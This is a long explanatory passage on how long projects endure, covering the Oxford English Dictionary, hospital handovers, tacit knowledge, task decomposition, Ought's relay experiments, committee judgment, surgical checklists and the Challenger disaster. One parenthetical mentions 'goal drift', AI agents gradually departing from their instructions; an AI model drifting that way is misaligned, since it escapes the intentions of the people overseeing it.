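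In 1899 Murray wrote that five sixths of the quotations he printed came from slips collected since he took over. To check, he counted a random bundle of 100 slips on its way to the printer and found 82 new and 18 old. He added that he often wished he had burned the old collection and started again. The Society had gathered at least two million of the five million slips before 1879, so on these figures an old slip was about a third as likely to reach print as a new one. *Examining the OED* raises the possibility that he was exaggerating.

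The early records did carry the project through eighteen bad years, but much was lost. The goal survived best, because the Society had published a description of the dictionary it wanted, which Murray could read. The quotations survived in part. Hardly anyone had recorded who held which letters or how far each person had got, so Murray had to find out by writing to people. Because he couldn't trust many of the slips, he and his staff also had to search again for words that earlier volunteers had supposedly covered.

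### The schedule and the editors

Murray expected to need three years of preparation and then ten years to produce about 7,000 pages. The preparation went to plan, and printing began in May 1882. But the first instalment, published in 1884, reached only "ant", and the last volume came out on 19 April 1928, almost 46 years after printing began. The finished dictionary had 15,490 pages.

Two causes contributed about equally to this delay. The dictionary was 2.2 times as long as planned, and the editors produced roughly 340 pages a year instead of 700. Together they turned a ten-year project into a 46-year one. The Press tried to control the length by comparing each section with the same stretch of the American dictionary Webster's. After a quarrel in 1896, it settled for eight pages for every page of Webster's, but by the letter T the ratio had risen to twelve, according to a review of Peter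 Gilliver's history, *The Making of the Oxford English Dictionary* (2016).

Six editors worked on the first edition, and four of them did not see it finished.

| Editor | Years | Part in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Coleridge | 1859–1861 | Set up the slips and the first rules; died before any publication |
| Frederick Furnivall | 1861–1879 | Recruited readers and sub-editors; published no part of the dictionary |
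| James Murray | 1879–1915 | Edited 7,207 pages; died with T almost complete |
| Henry Bradley | 1889–1923 | Ran a second team in parallel; died with W unfinished |
| William Craigie | 1901–1928 | Ran a third team; completed W after taking a post in Chicago |
| C. T. Onions | 1914–1928 | Ran a fourth team; edited X, Y and Z |

Murray's death set the dictionary back far less than Coleridge's had, though Murray was much more important to it. By 1915 the slips were in one place and in order, three other editors were at work, and thousands of printed pages showed how Murray had treated every kind of word. He had settled the policy and style in the early years, and according to OUPblog, the Press's own blog, the later editors matched their work to his as closely as they could.

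The first volume, published under Murray himself, lacked the word "bondmaid" because its slips had gone astray. Murray later wrote that at least thirty people had handled the text between manuscript and print without noticing the omission. A missing slip leaves no gap in a sorted pile, so people can't find this sort of error by reading the record more carefully. They have to compare it with another list, such as another dictionary.

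### Handovers in hospitals

The dictionary is a single case, and nobody can rerun it with better notes. Hospitals are easier to study because doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift, and researchers can count the mistakes that follow.

Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a standard form of handover in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Its name, I-PASS, gives the headings that a junior doctor has to cover:

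- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong, and what to do then)
- synthesis by receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back

The headings follow the boat owner's notes fairly closely. The first two describe the present state, and the action list gives the next steps. There is no separate heading for the goal, which doctors can mostly take for granted, or for failed treatments, which have to go in the summary. The last item lets the writer find out at once what the reader has misunderstood, which a note left on a desk can't do.

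The researchers measured errors for six months before the programme and six months after it, over 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Doctors still spent about two and a half minutes discussing each patient, so the improvement didn't come from longer conversations.

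The study had no control hospitals, and The Hospitalist (2015), a magazine for hospital doctors, points out that a before-and-after comparison can't establish cause. Something else could have reduced errors over the same period. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed (3.0 against 2.8 per 100 admissions), which is some evidence against this, because a general improvement in care, or sicker patients in the first period, might well have affected it too. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training and feedback from senior doctors who watched handovers, so the study can't show how much the headings would achieve alone.

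### What people cannot write down

I-PASS works between doctors who have had much the same training. A doctor can act on "watch for sepsis" without further explanation, but the instruction is nearly useless to someone without medical training. Every record depends on what its reader already knows, and writers often don't realise how much knowledge they are assuming. People also have know-how that they cannot fully write down, called tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle.

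In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a new kind of gas laser announced by a Canadian defence laboratory. *The TEA Set* (1974) reported that no laboratory had succeeded by using written accounts alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Advice from someone who knew the subject well but had never built one was not enough.

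Part of the trouble was that some of the scientists were rivals and deliberately kept details back. But Collins later described a detail that nobody was hiding. The wire from a large capacitor to the laser's upper electrode had to be short, and early builders did not know this. Those who copied a working machine put the capacitor in the same awkward position and so got a short wire by accident. Someone who followed the circuit diagram could get every connection right and still have a laser that did not work, because circuit diagrams don't show wire length.

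Factories rely on such know-how too, and it can fade. C. Lanier Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study published in 2000, used production data for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner of which Lockheed built about 250 from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. Workers usually need fewer hours for each aircraft as they build more of them. But when Lockheed cut production in the later 1970s, the hours per aircraft went up again. Benkard explained this by letting experience decay:

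E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E is the stock of useful experience, counted in aircraft, q is the number built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. If δ were 1, no experience would be lost. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, which leaves 61 per cent after a year (0.96 to the power of 12). A factory that stopped for a year with 100 aircraft's worth of experience would restart with 61. One that kept building two a month would level off at 50, where the experience lost each month equals the experience gained.

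Lockheed also brought in a new version of the aircraft around this time, which could explain some of the extra hours. Benkard allowed for that by estimating how much experience carried over between versions, and still found forgetting. Lockheed presumably kept its drawings and instructions, so the loss more likely came from workers who left or moved to other jobs, taking with them many small tricks that weren't in the drawings.

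The US government had more trouble with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989, and the government needed more when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and worked out a method, but the new material had problems, which took until 2008 to solve and cost about $69 million.

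Better records and a few more of the old staff would have helped, but might not have been enough. According to a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, one of Fogbank's original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential. Modern suppliers purified the ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing they depended on it, so they could not have recorded this or told anyone.

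Written records are good at passing on facts, decisions and the reasons for decisions, as long as the writer knew them and the reader has the skill to use them. They are poor at passing on the skill itself. To preserve that skill, people have to work side by side for a time or keep making the product.

In Roell's interview *The best books on The Oxford English Dictionary*, Gilliver, who has worked on the dictionary since the 1980s, says that a lexicographer needs a feel for very fine distinctions of meaning, and doubts that anyone can be trained to have it. The Press relied on working experience rather than a manual to find later editors with that feel. Bradley worked alongside Murray before he ran his own team, Craigie had a trial under Bradley and then a year under Murray, and Onions spent almost twenty years as an assistant before he became an editor. Murray had received a ton and three-quarters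 of paper when he took over from Furnivall.

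## How can many short pieces of work add up to one long project?

Volunteers who read for the Oxford English Dictionary produced slips that were useful even if they never sent any more. Most projects are harder to divide. Nobody can cross half a bridge, and someone who inherits half a computer program may spend longer understanding it than writing a new one. People who stop and start can still complete a long project if somebody divides it so that each person's work remains useful after they stop.

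### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. They make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls, but Hora prospers while Tempus loses his shop. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again from the first part. Hora assembles ten parts at a time into units that hold together, then joins ten of these into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch, so a call undoes only the unit he is working on.

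Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call while either man is adding a part. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without a call to finish a watch, and Hora must add ten to finish a unit. Their chances of succeeding at any one attempt are:

Tempus: 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

Hora: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

Simon estimated how much longer Tempus takes by multiplying three ratios. For each watch, Hora completes 111 assemblies (100 small units, ten large ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes only one. But Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per call on average, and Hora loses about five, a ratio of 20. Tempus also needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly (0.90 divided by 0.000043).

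20 × 20,000 / 111 ≈ 3,600

Simon rounded this to "about four thousand". His estimate flatters Hora, because it counts only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten of them succeed and take all ten parts. An exact calculation halves the figure. If p is the chance of a call during one part and n is the number of parts in an assembly, the average number of parts a watchmaker handles for each assembly he completes, including repeats, is

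(1/(1 − p)^n − 1) / p

At one part a minute, Hora then needs about 20 hours for a watch and Tempus about 19 working years.

| Chance of a call per part | Parts Tempus handles per watch | Parts Hora handles per watch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 29,900 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Hora's design always requires 110 extra assembly steps per watch. He gains little from it when phone calls are rare, but when they are common, Tempus almost never finishes a watch. Stable intermediate results stop failures from compounding, and they matter most to workers who often stop partway, as people who forget and procrastinate do.

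Habits and commitments improve the odds of finishing by reducing the number of choices a person has to get right. Hora still faces every interruption, but he loses only a few minutes to each one.

### Mistakes that stay in the work

Hora knows at once when a unit has fallen apart. A mistake can be harder to notice, because a unit with a bent pin may still hold together, and he will then build it into the watch.

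Suppose a job has 100 steps, each relying on the ones before, and a worker gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is about 37 per cent. If the worker tests each step before going on, and catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Detecting and repairing mistakes before later steps build on them is called error correction.

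Simon illustrates a good test with a faulty safe. Its lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time, in about 50 tries each, or 500 in all.

Few long projects give such clear signals. A novelist may not discover until chapter nine that chapter three has the wrong narrator.

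### Where to make the cuts

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that people can do separately and then combine. Hora's watch is an example Simon invented, so it divides neatly, but some ways of splitting a real project are much better than others.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if it can be divided into parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm, but the rooms will still differ. After several days the whole building will be at one temperature. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through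 their average temperature. One thermometer per room is enough to follow these slower changes.

Simon compared the walls to the boundaries between departments. When a museum prepares an exhibition, the people who write the labels may argue over every sentence, but the carpenters only need to know how big the labels will be.

In a 1972 paper, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to find such cuts when dividing a program into modules, which are parts that different programmers can write separately. His example was a small program that makes an alphabetical index from lines of text. The obvious split follows the order of the work, with one module to read the lines, another to rearrange them, another to sort them and another to print them. But nearly all of these modules depend on how the program stores the text, so changing the storage means changing nearly all of them.

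Parnas suggested starting instead with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and putting each one in a single module that hides it from the others. Other modules then rely only on its interface, the agreed set of operations it provides, so a change in how data is stored affects only one module. Parnas compared the two designs by reasoning and did not test them on teams of programmers. He warned that his version could run more slowly if built in the usual way.

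Weak connections matter more as a team grows. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, n(n − 1)/2 pairs have to coordinate. That is 10 pairs for five people and 780 for 40.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs an hour's conversation. Ten people then have 310 hours left for the work itself, and 20 people have 420. But 30 people have only 330, and 40 people have 40 hours between them. If those 40 people split into eight teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, they form 108 pairs and have 1,384 hours left. (This assumes that an hour between two leaders is enough to keep their teams in step.)

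Brooks also pointed out that newcomers need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. He concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Fred Brooks didn't accept Parnas's advice at first. He objected that it depended on people defining the interfaces perfectly, which he called "a recipe for disaster". His own team had tried to let every programmer see everything. In the 1995 edition of The Mythical Man-Month, he wrote that Parnas had been right.

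### Ten minutes each

Ought, an American non-profit research organisation, tested how small the pieces of work can be. It was interested in building AI systems out of many small pieces of thinking, and wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems that way. It used the term factored cognition for splitting a thinking task into small parts that someone can solve without knowing the whole.

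In a relay experiment from September to November 2018, volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each. Each player inherited a shared document of notes and a page of code from the previous player, added to them and left. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle.

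This was probably not as bad as it looks. Players spent an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but they spread the time unevenly. Only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people, so many got too little work. Ought (2018) noted that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans think inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay, but they didn't make a rigorous comparison.

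In Ought's experiment, one player sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. The same player made the most progress when earlier players had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Ought thought it also seemed helpful to spend part of a turn organising and simplifying the notes for the next player, though it did not yet know which strategies worked best. Players usually needed several attempts to get used to working this way.

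The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. They made real progress, but one wrong line of code was still there at the end. Each player had ten minutes, which wasn't enough for anyone to both understand the program and find the fault. Ought found that tests for separate parts of a puzzle seemed to help.

### Questions inside questions

Ought also tried splitting a task into a tree. One person breaks a question into smaller ones and passes them to others, who can break them up again. In seven one-hour sessions in 2018, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, mostly with 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The groups solved only a few questions, although Ought expected that they could have solved most of them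 with more time.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that tasks of any interesting complexity needed extremely large trees. The researchers therefore began splitting up the work of checking answers instead, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In these experiments, a judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The judge could question the experts, and another judge then decided which reply to believe.

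These trees also grew, and in an extreme case 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. Individual judges also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought started giving the same question to several people and taking a vote, a method that developers now use with AI agents.

In a later, simpler trial, Ought (2020) had experts read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw just one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges found every step likely.

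With the most favourable settings, which the researchers chose afterwards, the method accepted ten of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. That made 69 per cent of its verdicts correct, compared with about half for guessing. Two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent, so the judges' combined verdicts carried some information but were not reliable.

One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made this clear to anyone who read all of it, but no short quotation could correct the mistake. Each step looked reasonable to the person judging it. In Simon's terms, the review was not "nearly decomposable", because the meaning of one sentence depended on many others.

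The judges were also bad at noticing what was missing, which contributed to their accepting eight of the nine false claims in Ought's study of wrongly accepted arguments. Similarly, the thirty people who handled the dictionary's proofs did not notice that "bondmaid" was missing.

### Organisations that last six weeks

The relay players had no one in charge and very little time. A group at Stanford University gave online freelancers longer tasks and a boss.

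The group had started with fixed chains of small tasks. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) had paid experts do the tasks and hand over the work after each one. These teams needed half the work time of teams that managed themselves. But Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said that with this method "you could assemble a car, but you couldn't design a car." The chains kept failing on open-ended projects because nobody could list all the tasks in advance.

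*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) describes software, built at Stanford, that organizes freelancers like a film crew. Members of a film crew may never have met, but they can work together because each knows what a director or a sound engineer does. The software hired freelancers into defined roles like these, usually within about 14 minutes, and placed them in teams under leaders. Any worker could also copy the project plan, change it and send the new version to the person above them for approval.

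The researchers gave three people from outside their group a budget and six weeks each. The three projects were an app for ambulance crews to report injuries on the way to hospital, a storytelling card game, and a website for planning business workshops. Together, the projects employed 93 freelancers, who did 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. A typical task took about three hours. All three projects met the deadline, and outside experts rated the results as acceptable.

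The three organisations kept changing their plans. Team leaders proposed 68 per cent of the 566 changes, and ordinary workers proposed 22 per cent. For example, when trials with users showed that the ambulance app didn't suit the most serious cases, the team leaders added 15 tasks to redesign it.

The weak point was how well the pieces fit together. Twelve poets wrote verses for the card game, and their work varied so much in tone and quality that the leaders hired another poet to make it consistent. Valentine and colleagues report that all three leaders were satisfied. But in Quartz's *Forget the on-demand worker*, Daniel Steinbock, one of the game's creators, said he wasn't impressed, and he later hired other freelancers to remake the whole thing. "We couldn't outsource our product vision to someone who grabbed a quick gig," he said. Bernstein conceded that the system might suit projects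 that value speed and low cost over quality.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a small permanent team would have done better for the same money, about $89,000 in total. The leaders tended to rehire people who had already worked for them, which saved explaining the project again and made the flash organisations more like ordinary ones in that respect.

### Who makes the split, and who joins the parts

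The legal scholar Yochai Benkler wrote in 2002, in a passage that Bernstein (2017) quotes, that what scattered volunteers can do together is limited by whether the project divides into modules, how small those modules are, and how much work it takes to combine them, but not by the project's size.

On this view, only part of the work on the dictionary was easy to divide. Thousands of strangers could supply slips, because copying out a quotation required no knowledge of the rest of the dictionary. Working out the senses of a word from a bundle of slips was much harder to divide, and it kept four teams of editors busy for decades.

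Someone who understands the whole project fairly well also has to divide it. Ought had hoped that people would find good ways of dividing questions as they played its game and tried to win. They mostly didn't, and Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on the problem full-time. Even if very long tasks are the easiest to divide, as some AI researchers expect, someone still has to choose the parts and check that they fit.

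The Stanford leaders could do this themselves because their projects lasted only six weeks. On a thirty-year project, whoever divided the work will probably have left before the parts come together, and someone else will have to know how they should fit.

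## How do organisations keep to a goal, and how often do their long projects succeed?

When the person who planned a thirty-year project leaves, an organisation can appoint someone else to the same job. The German sociologist Max Weber thought this was one of the main differences between modern administration and older kinds, in which a lord's steward often treated his powers and papers as his own property. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, Weber described offices, such as a tax inspector's, whose powers are set by written rules. The holder draws a salary, doesn't own the office, and keeps its files apart from his private papers. When he retires, his successor takes over the files and has the same powers over the same taxpayers. By contrast, Furnivall's volunteers kept the dictionary's slips in their own homes, so a whole letter of the alphabet could vanish when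 one person lost interest.

Weber contrasted offices with charismatic authority, in which people obey a leader for his personal gifts. He thought that when such a leader dies, the followers can stay together only by making his role more like an office, with rules for choosing the next holder.

### Premises and routines

An office settles who will decide, but two successive inspectors could still decide in opposite ways. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon argued that organisations steer people by supplying some of the premises they reason from. For example, a bank gives a loan officer a value (avoid loans that customers can't repay) and a rule (lend at most four times a year's income), and she finds out what the applicant earns. The decision is hers, but a colleague with different opinions would probably make the same one. She needn't care about the bank's future either. Simon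 thought employees follow instructions without judging their merits as long as the instructions fall within certain limits, which he called the zone of acceptance.

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman looked for such influences in five districts of the US Forest Service for *The Forest Ranger* (1960). Many trees take longer to mature than a ranger's career. The rangers worked far apart and moved to new districts every few years, yet Kaufman found they mostly kept to the service's policy. Manuals settled many questions in advance. Rangers kept diaries of how they spent their working time, and inspectors checked the diaries and the forests. Kaufman thought the frequent moves helped, because rangers became more attached to the service than to any one district.

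Organisations also rely on routines, repeated patterns of action that nobody decides afresh each time. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that organisations store most of their know-how in routines. In a restaurant kitchen, the cook at the grill starts the steak when she hears a certain call, and the waiter comes when he hears a bell. Nobody has to know the whole sequence. If the waiter leaves, the others keep giving the same signals, and his replacement learns the job from them. Nelson and Winter thought that such knowledge lasts mainly because people keep using it, which fits the way Lockheed's workers became less efficient when production slowed.

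They also described a routine as a truce. The cook and the waiter may disagree about who should carry the plates, but they have settled into an arrangement and don't reopen the argument every evening. This resembles Bratman's point that a person's plans work because she doesn't keep reconsidering them.

The Ise shrine in Japan shows how long a routine can last. Since 690, carpenters have rebuilt its wooden halls about every twenty years, often enough for the young workers on one rebuilding to lead the next. Civil wars interrupted the cycle for more than a century, but the priests revived it, and the 62nd rebuilding took place in 2013.

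### Motives that members lack

Few people would inspect drains for their whole careers just because they cared about the sewer network, so a city pays them. Regular pay also brings the reward closer, as an intermediate deadline does. Under the hyperbolic formula with a k of 0.01 per day, people value a reward 100 days away at half its size. A builder who will receive 100,000 when a bridge opens in ten years values that reward today at about 2,700. If he receives the same sum in 120 monthly payments, he values it at about 9,600, and the next payment is never more than a month away.

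Budgets and audits work more like commitment devices. A council that sets aside money for the bridge in January makes it harder to spend that money on a festival in June, and an auditor later checks where it went. People who break their own resolutions usually have no one else checking on them.

Pay can also pull people away from the goal, because employers can pay only for what they can measure. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, gives the example of universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. In a worse case, regulators fined the American bank Wells Fargo in 2016 after employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened about two million accounts that customers may not have asked for.

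### How three consistent people make an inconsistent committee

Suppose the council has three members, Anna, Ben and Carla, who have agreed to replace the old bridge only if it is unsafe (P) and the town can afford a new one (Q). They vote on P, on Q, and on "P and Q".

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

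Each of the three members has consistent views, but the council as a whole now holds that the bridge is unsafe, that the town can afford a new one, and that these two claims are not both true. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can always give a group a complete and consistent set of views, including whatever follows logically from them, if it must also work for any mixture of consistent individual opinions, give no member special weight, and treat every proposition in the same way.

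The proof is short for three members. In the table, P has two supporters (Anna and Ben), Q has two (Anna and Carla), and "not both P and Q" has two (Ben and Carla). If the group treats all members equally and all propositions equally, it must give all three propositions the same verdict. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because rejecting "not both P and Q" means accepting both P and Q.

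It is hard to say how often this happens in real committees. If each of the three members were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on P and Q, it would happen in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. Colleagues tend to agree more than this assumes, but they also vote on many more than three connected questions.

The votes needn't take place on the same day. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well vote no, although each earlier majority was sincere and nobody has changed their mind. A group that is inconsistent can therefore become incoherent over time.

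Groups avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. The council can vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest from the results. It then builds the bridge, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees vote on whether a danger at work is serious, whether a safety device would work, and whether they could bear the pay cut needed to buy it. Each point gets two votes out of three, so the rule commits the group to buying the device, even though all three oppose it.

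The group can also let a chair decide whenever the votes conflict, but this makes the members unequal. List and Pettit think company directors often have this power in practice, though the shareholders can revolt. Or the group can require a larger majority. With k propositions, contradictions become impossible if each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. The council has three propositions, so each would need more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three members. With the votes in the table, the council would then have no view on any of the propositions.

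The consistency in these cases comes from the rule, since the members were all consistent and that wasn't enough to make the group consistent. A council whose members are muddled or forgetful can probably still keep a consistent record if its rules make each decision follow from earlier ones. But somebody has to choose which questions come first, and people who disagree about the bridge may disagree about that too.

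### Reading the list aloud

Rules help only if people follow them, and hospitals have tested a simple way to make sure they do. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item list that surgical teams confirm aloud at three moments: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks whether it has the right patient and the right part of the body, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

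The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the list came in with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications from 11 to 7 per cent. To see more directly what the list changed, the team also checked whether patients got six basic precautions, such as the antibiotics and the sponge count. The share who got all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

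The study had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were measuring them. Ontario made its hospitals report publicly on their use of checklists, which allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues to study the effect in ordinary conditions in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both changes were small enough to be chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise, but they rule out a fall by nearly half.

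The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the four hospitals in rich countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, and that drop could have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals probably had less to gain than a district hospital in Tanzania.

The Ontario hospitals may also have used the list badly. They reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations, but they were reporting on themselves, and the province required no team training. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among the patients with a complete list. (Some of that difference must come from the patients, since a team rushing to save someone's life has less time for a list.)

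Doctors who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's method in an article from Longwoods, a Canadian health-care publisher. Researchers have since pooled many studies and consistently found fewer deaths and complications with the checklist. But *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of those pooled analyses, rates confidence in them as critically low. The checklist probably does some good where teams use it properly, and much less where a nurse ticks the boxes alone.

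### How organisations drift

A hospital that ticks boxes to satisfy a ministry is an example of what the American sociologist Robert Merton called the displacement of goals. In a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, he explained that an organisation needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them for it. After some years the staff value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in unforeseen cases where doing so defeats their purpose.

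Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who had applied for American citizenship and piloted the first flight over the South Pole for an American expedition. Officials ruled that his time in Antarctica broke the requirement of five years' continuous residence.

The Forest Service also had a rule that worked against its purpose, which was to protect the forests. In 1935 it told its staff to put out every fire by ten o'clock on the morning after it was reported, and it kept to that rule for about forty years. But many forests need small fires, and without them dead wood and undergrowth built up and fed larger ones. The mistake came partly from ignorance of how forests work, so Merton's account explains only some of it. Still, an organisation that is good at making its members follow rules will also be good at making them follow bad ones.

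In other cases organisations relax the standard itself. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she showed that engineers had known about damage to the rings since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the engineers studied the damage, worked out that the rings had enough margin, and flew again. When they next saw similar damage, they accepted it as within their experience. Later they accepted worse damage too.

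Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued against the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the safety rules, because she found that they had mostly followed them. Each review compared the latest damage with what earlier reviews had accepted, and hardly anyone went back to the original design. If every review allows just 10 per cent more than the one before, the tenth allows about 2.6 times as much as the starting point. (Researchers use a similar term, goal drift, for AI agents that gradually depart from their instructions.)

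The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers from the company that made its boosters warned at a meeting that cold could stiffen the rubber rings sealing the booster joints. The people at the meeting looked for a link between temperature and ring damage only among the flights that had damage, and saw no clear pattern. The commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage, and found that all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

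### A wheat field since 1843

A long project can change without drifting from its goal. In 1843 John Lawes, a fertiliser manufacturer, and the chemist Henry Gilbert began growing winter wheat on a field called Broadbalk, at Rothamsted in southern England, with different fertilisers on different strips. The experiment is still running. According to *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, Lawes and Gilbert wanted to know how much grain such land could yield and for how long, which nutrients would run out first, and how far the answers would apply to other British farms.

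Lawes paid for the field experiment from his business and set up a trust to continue it after his death, according to an interview in Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. The British government later took over the management. The trust worked as a commitment device because it reserved money for the field when Lawes could no longer change his mind or argue for the work.

Broadbalk seems to have kept its first purpose and gained others, although people often describe it as a project that lasted while its purpose changed. Paul Poulton, a scientist at Rothamsted, describes the experiment on the Rothamsted Research website as "still serving its original purpose". Soil scientists have also used its records for questions that Lawes and Gilbert never asked. For example, Rothamsted Research (2024) reports that data from Broadbalk and other long experiments helped to build and test RothC,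 a computer model of soil carbon that more than 3,600 scientists have used.

The staff now sow modern varieties of wheat, spray pesticides, add chalk to the soil, and rotate crops on part of the field. But they have given some plots the same fertiliser or manure every year since autumn 1843, except when they left a section fallow. Because they make a few changes deliberately and hold the rest constant, they can still compare today's harvests with the old records. The shuttle engineers also had a fixed reference, the original design, but they stopped checking against it in their reviews.

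Lawes and Gilbert had also picked a question that suits a very long project. The only way to find out how long the land will last is to keep growing crops on it, and each harvest is a result in itself, like a slip for the dictionary.

### How often large projects keep their promises

Broadbalk, the dictionary and the cathedral are famous projects, and so a poor guide to ordinary ones. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting the accounts of large projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate when the decision to build was made.

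| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

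About half of the projects (5,596) went over budget. The averages can be misleading because a few disasters pull them up. Only 18 per cent of the information technology projects went more than 50 per cent over. If the rest had come in on budget on average, those 18 per cent would have had to overrun by about 400 per cent to produce the average for all information technology projects.

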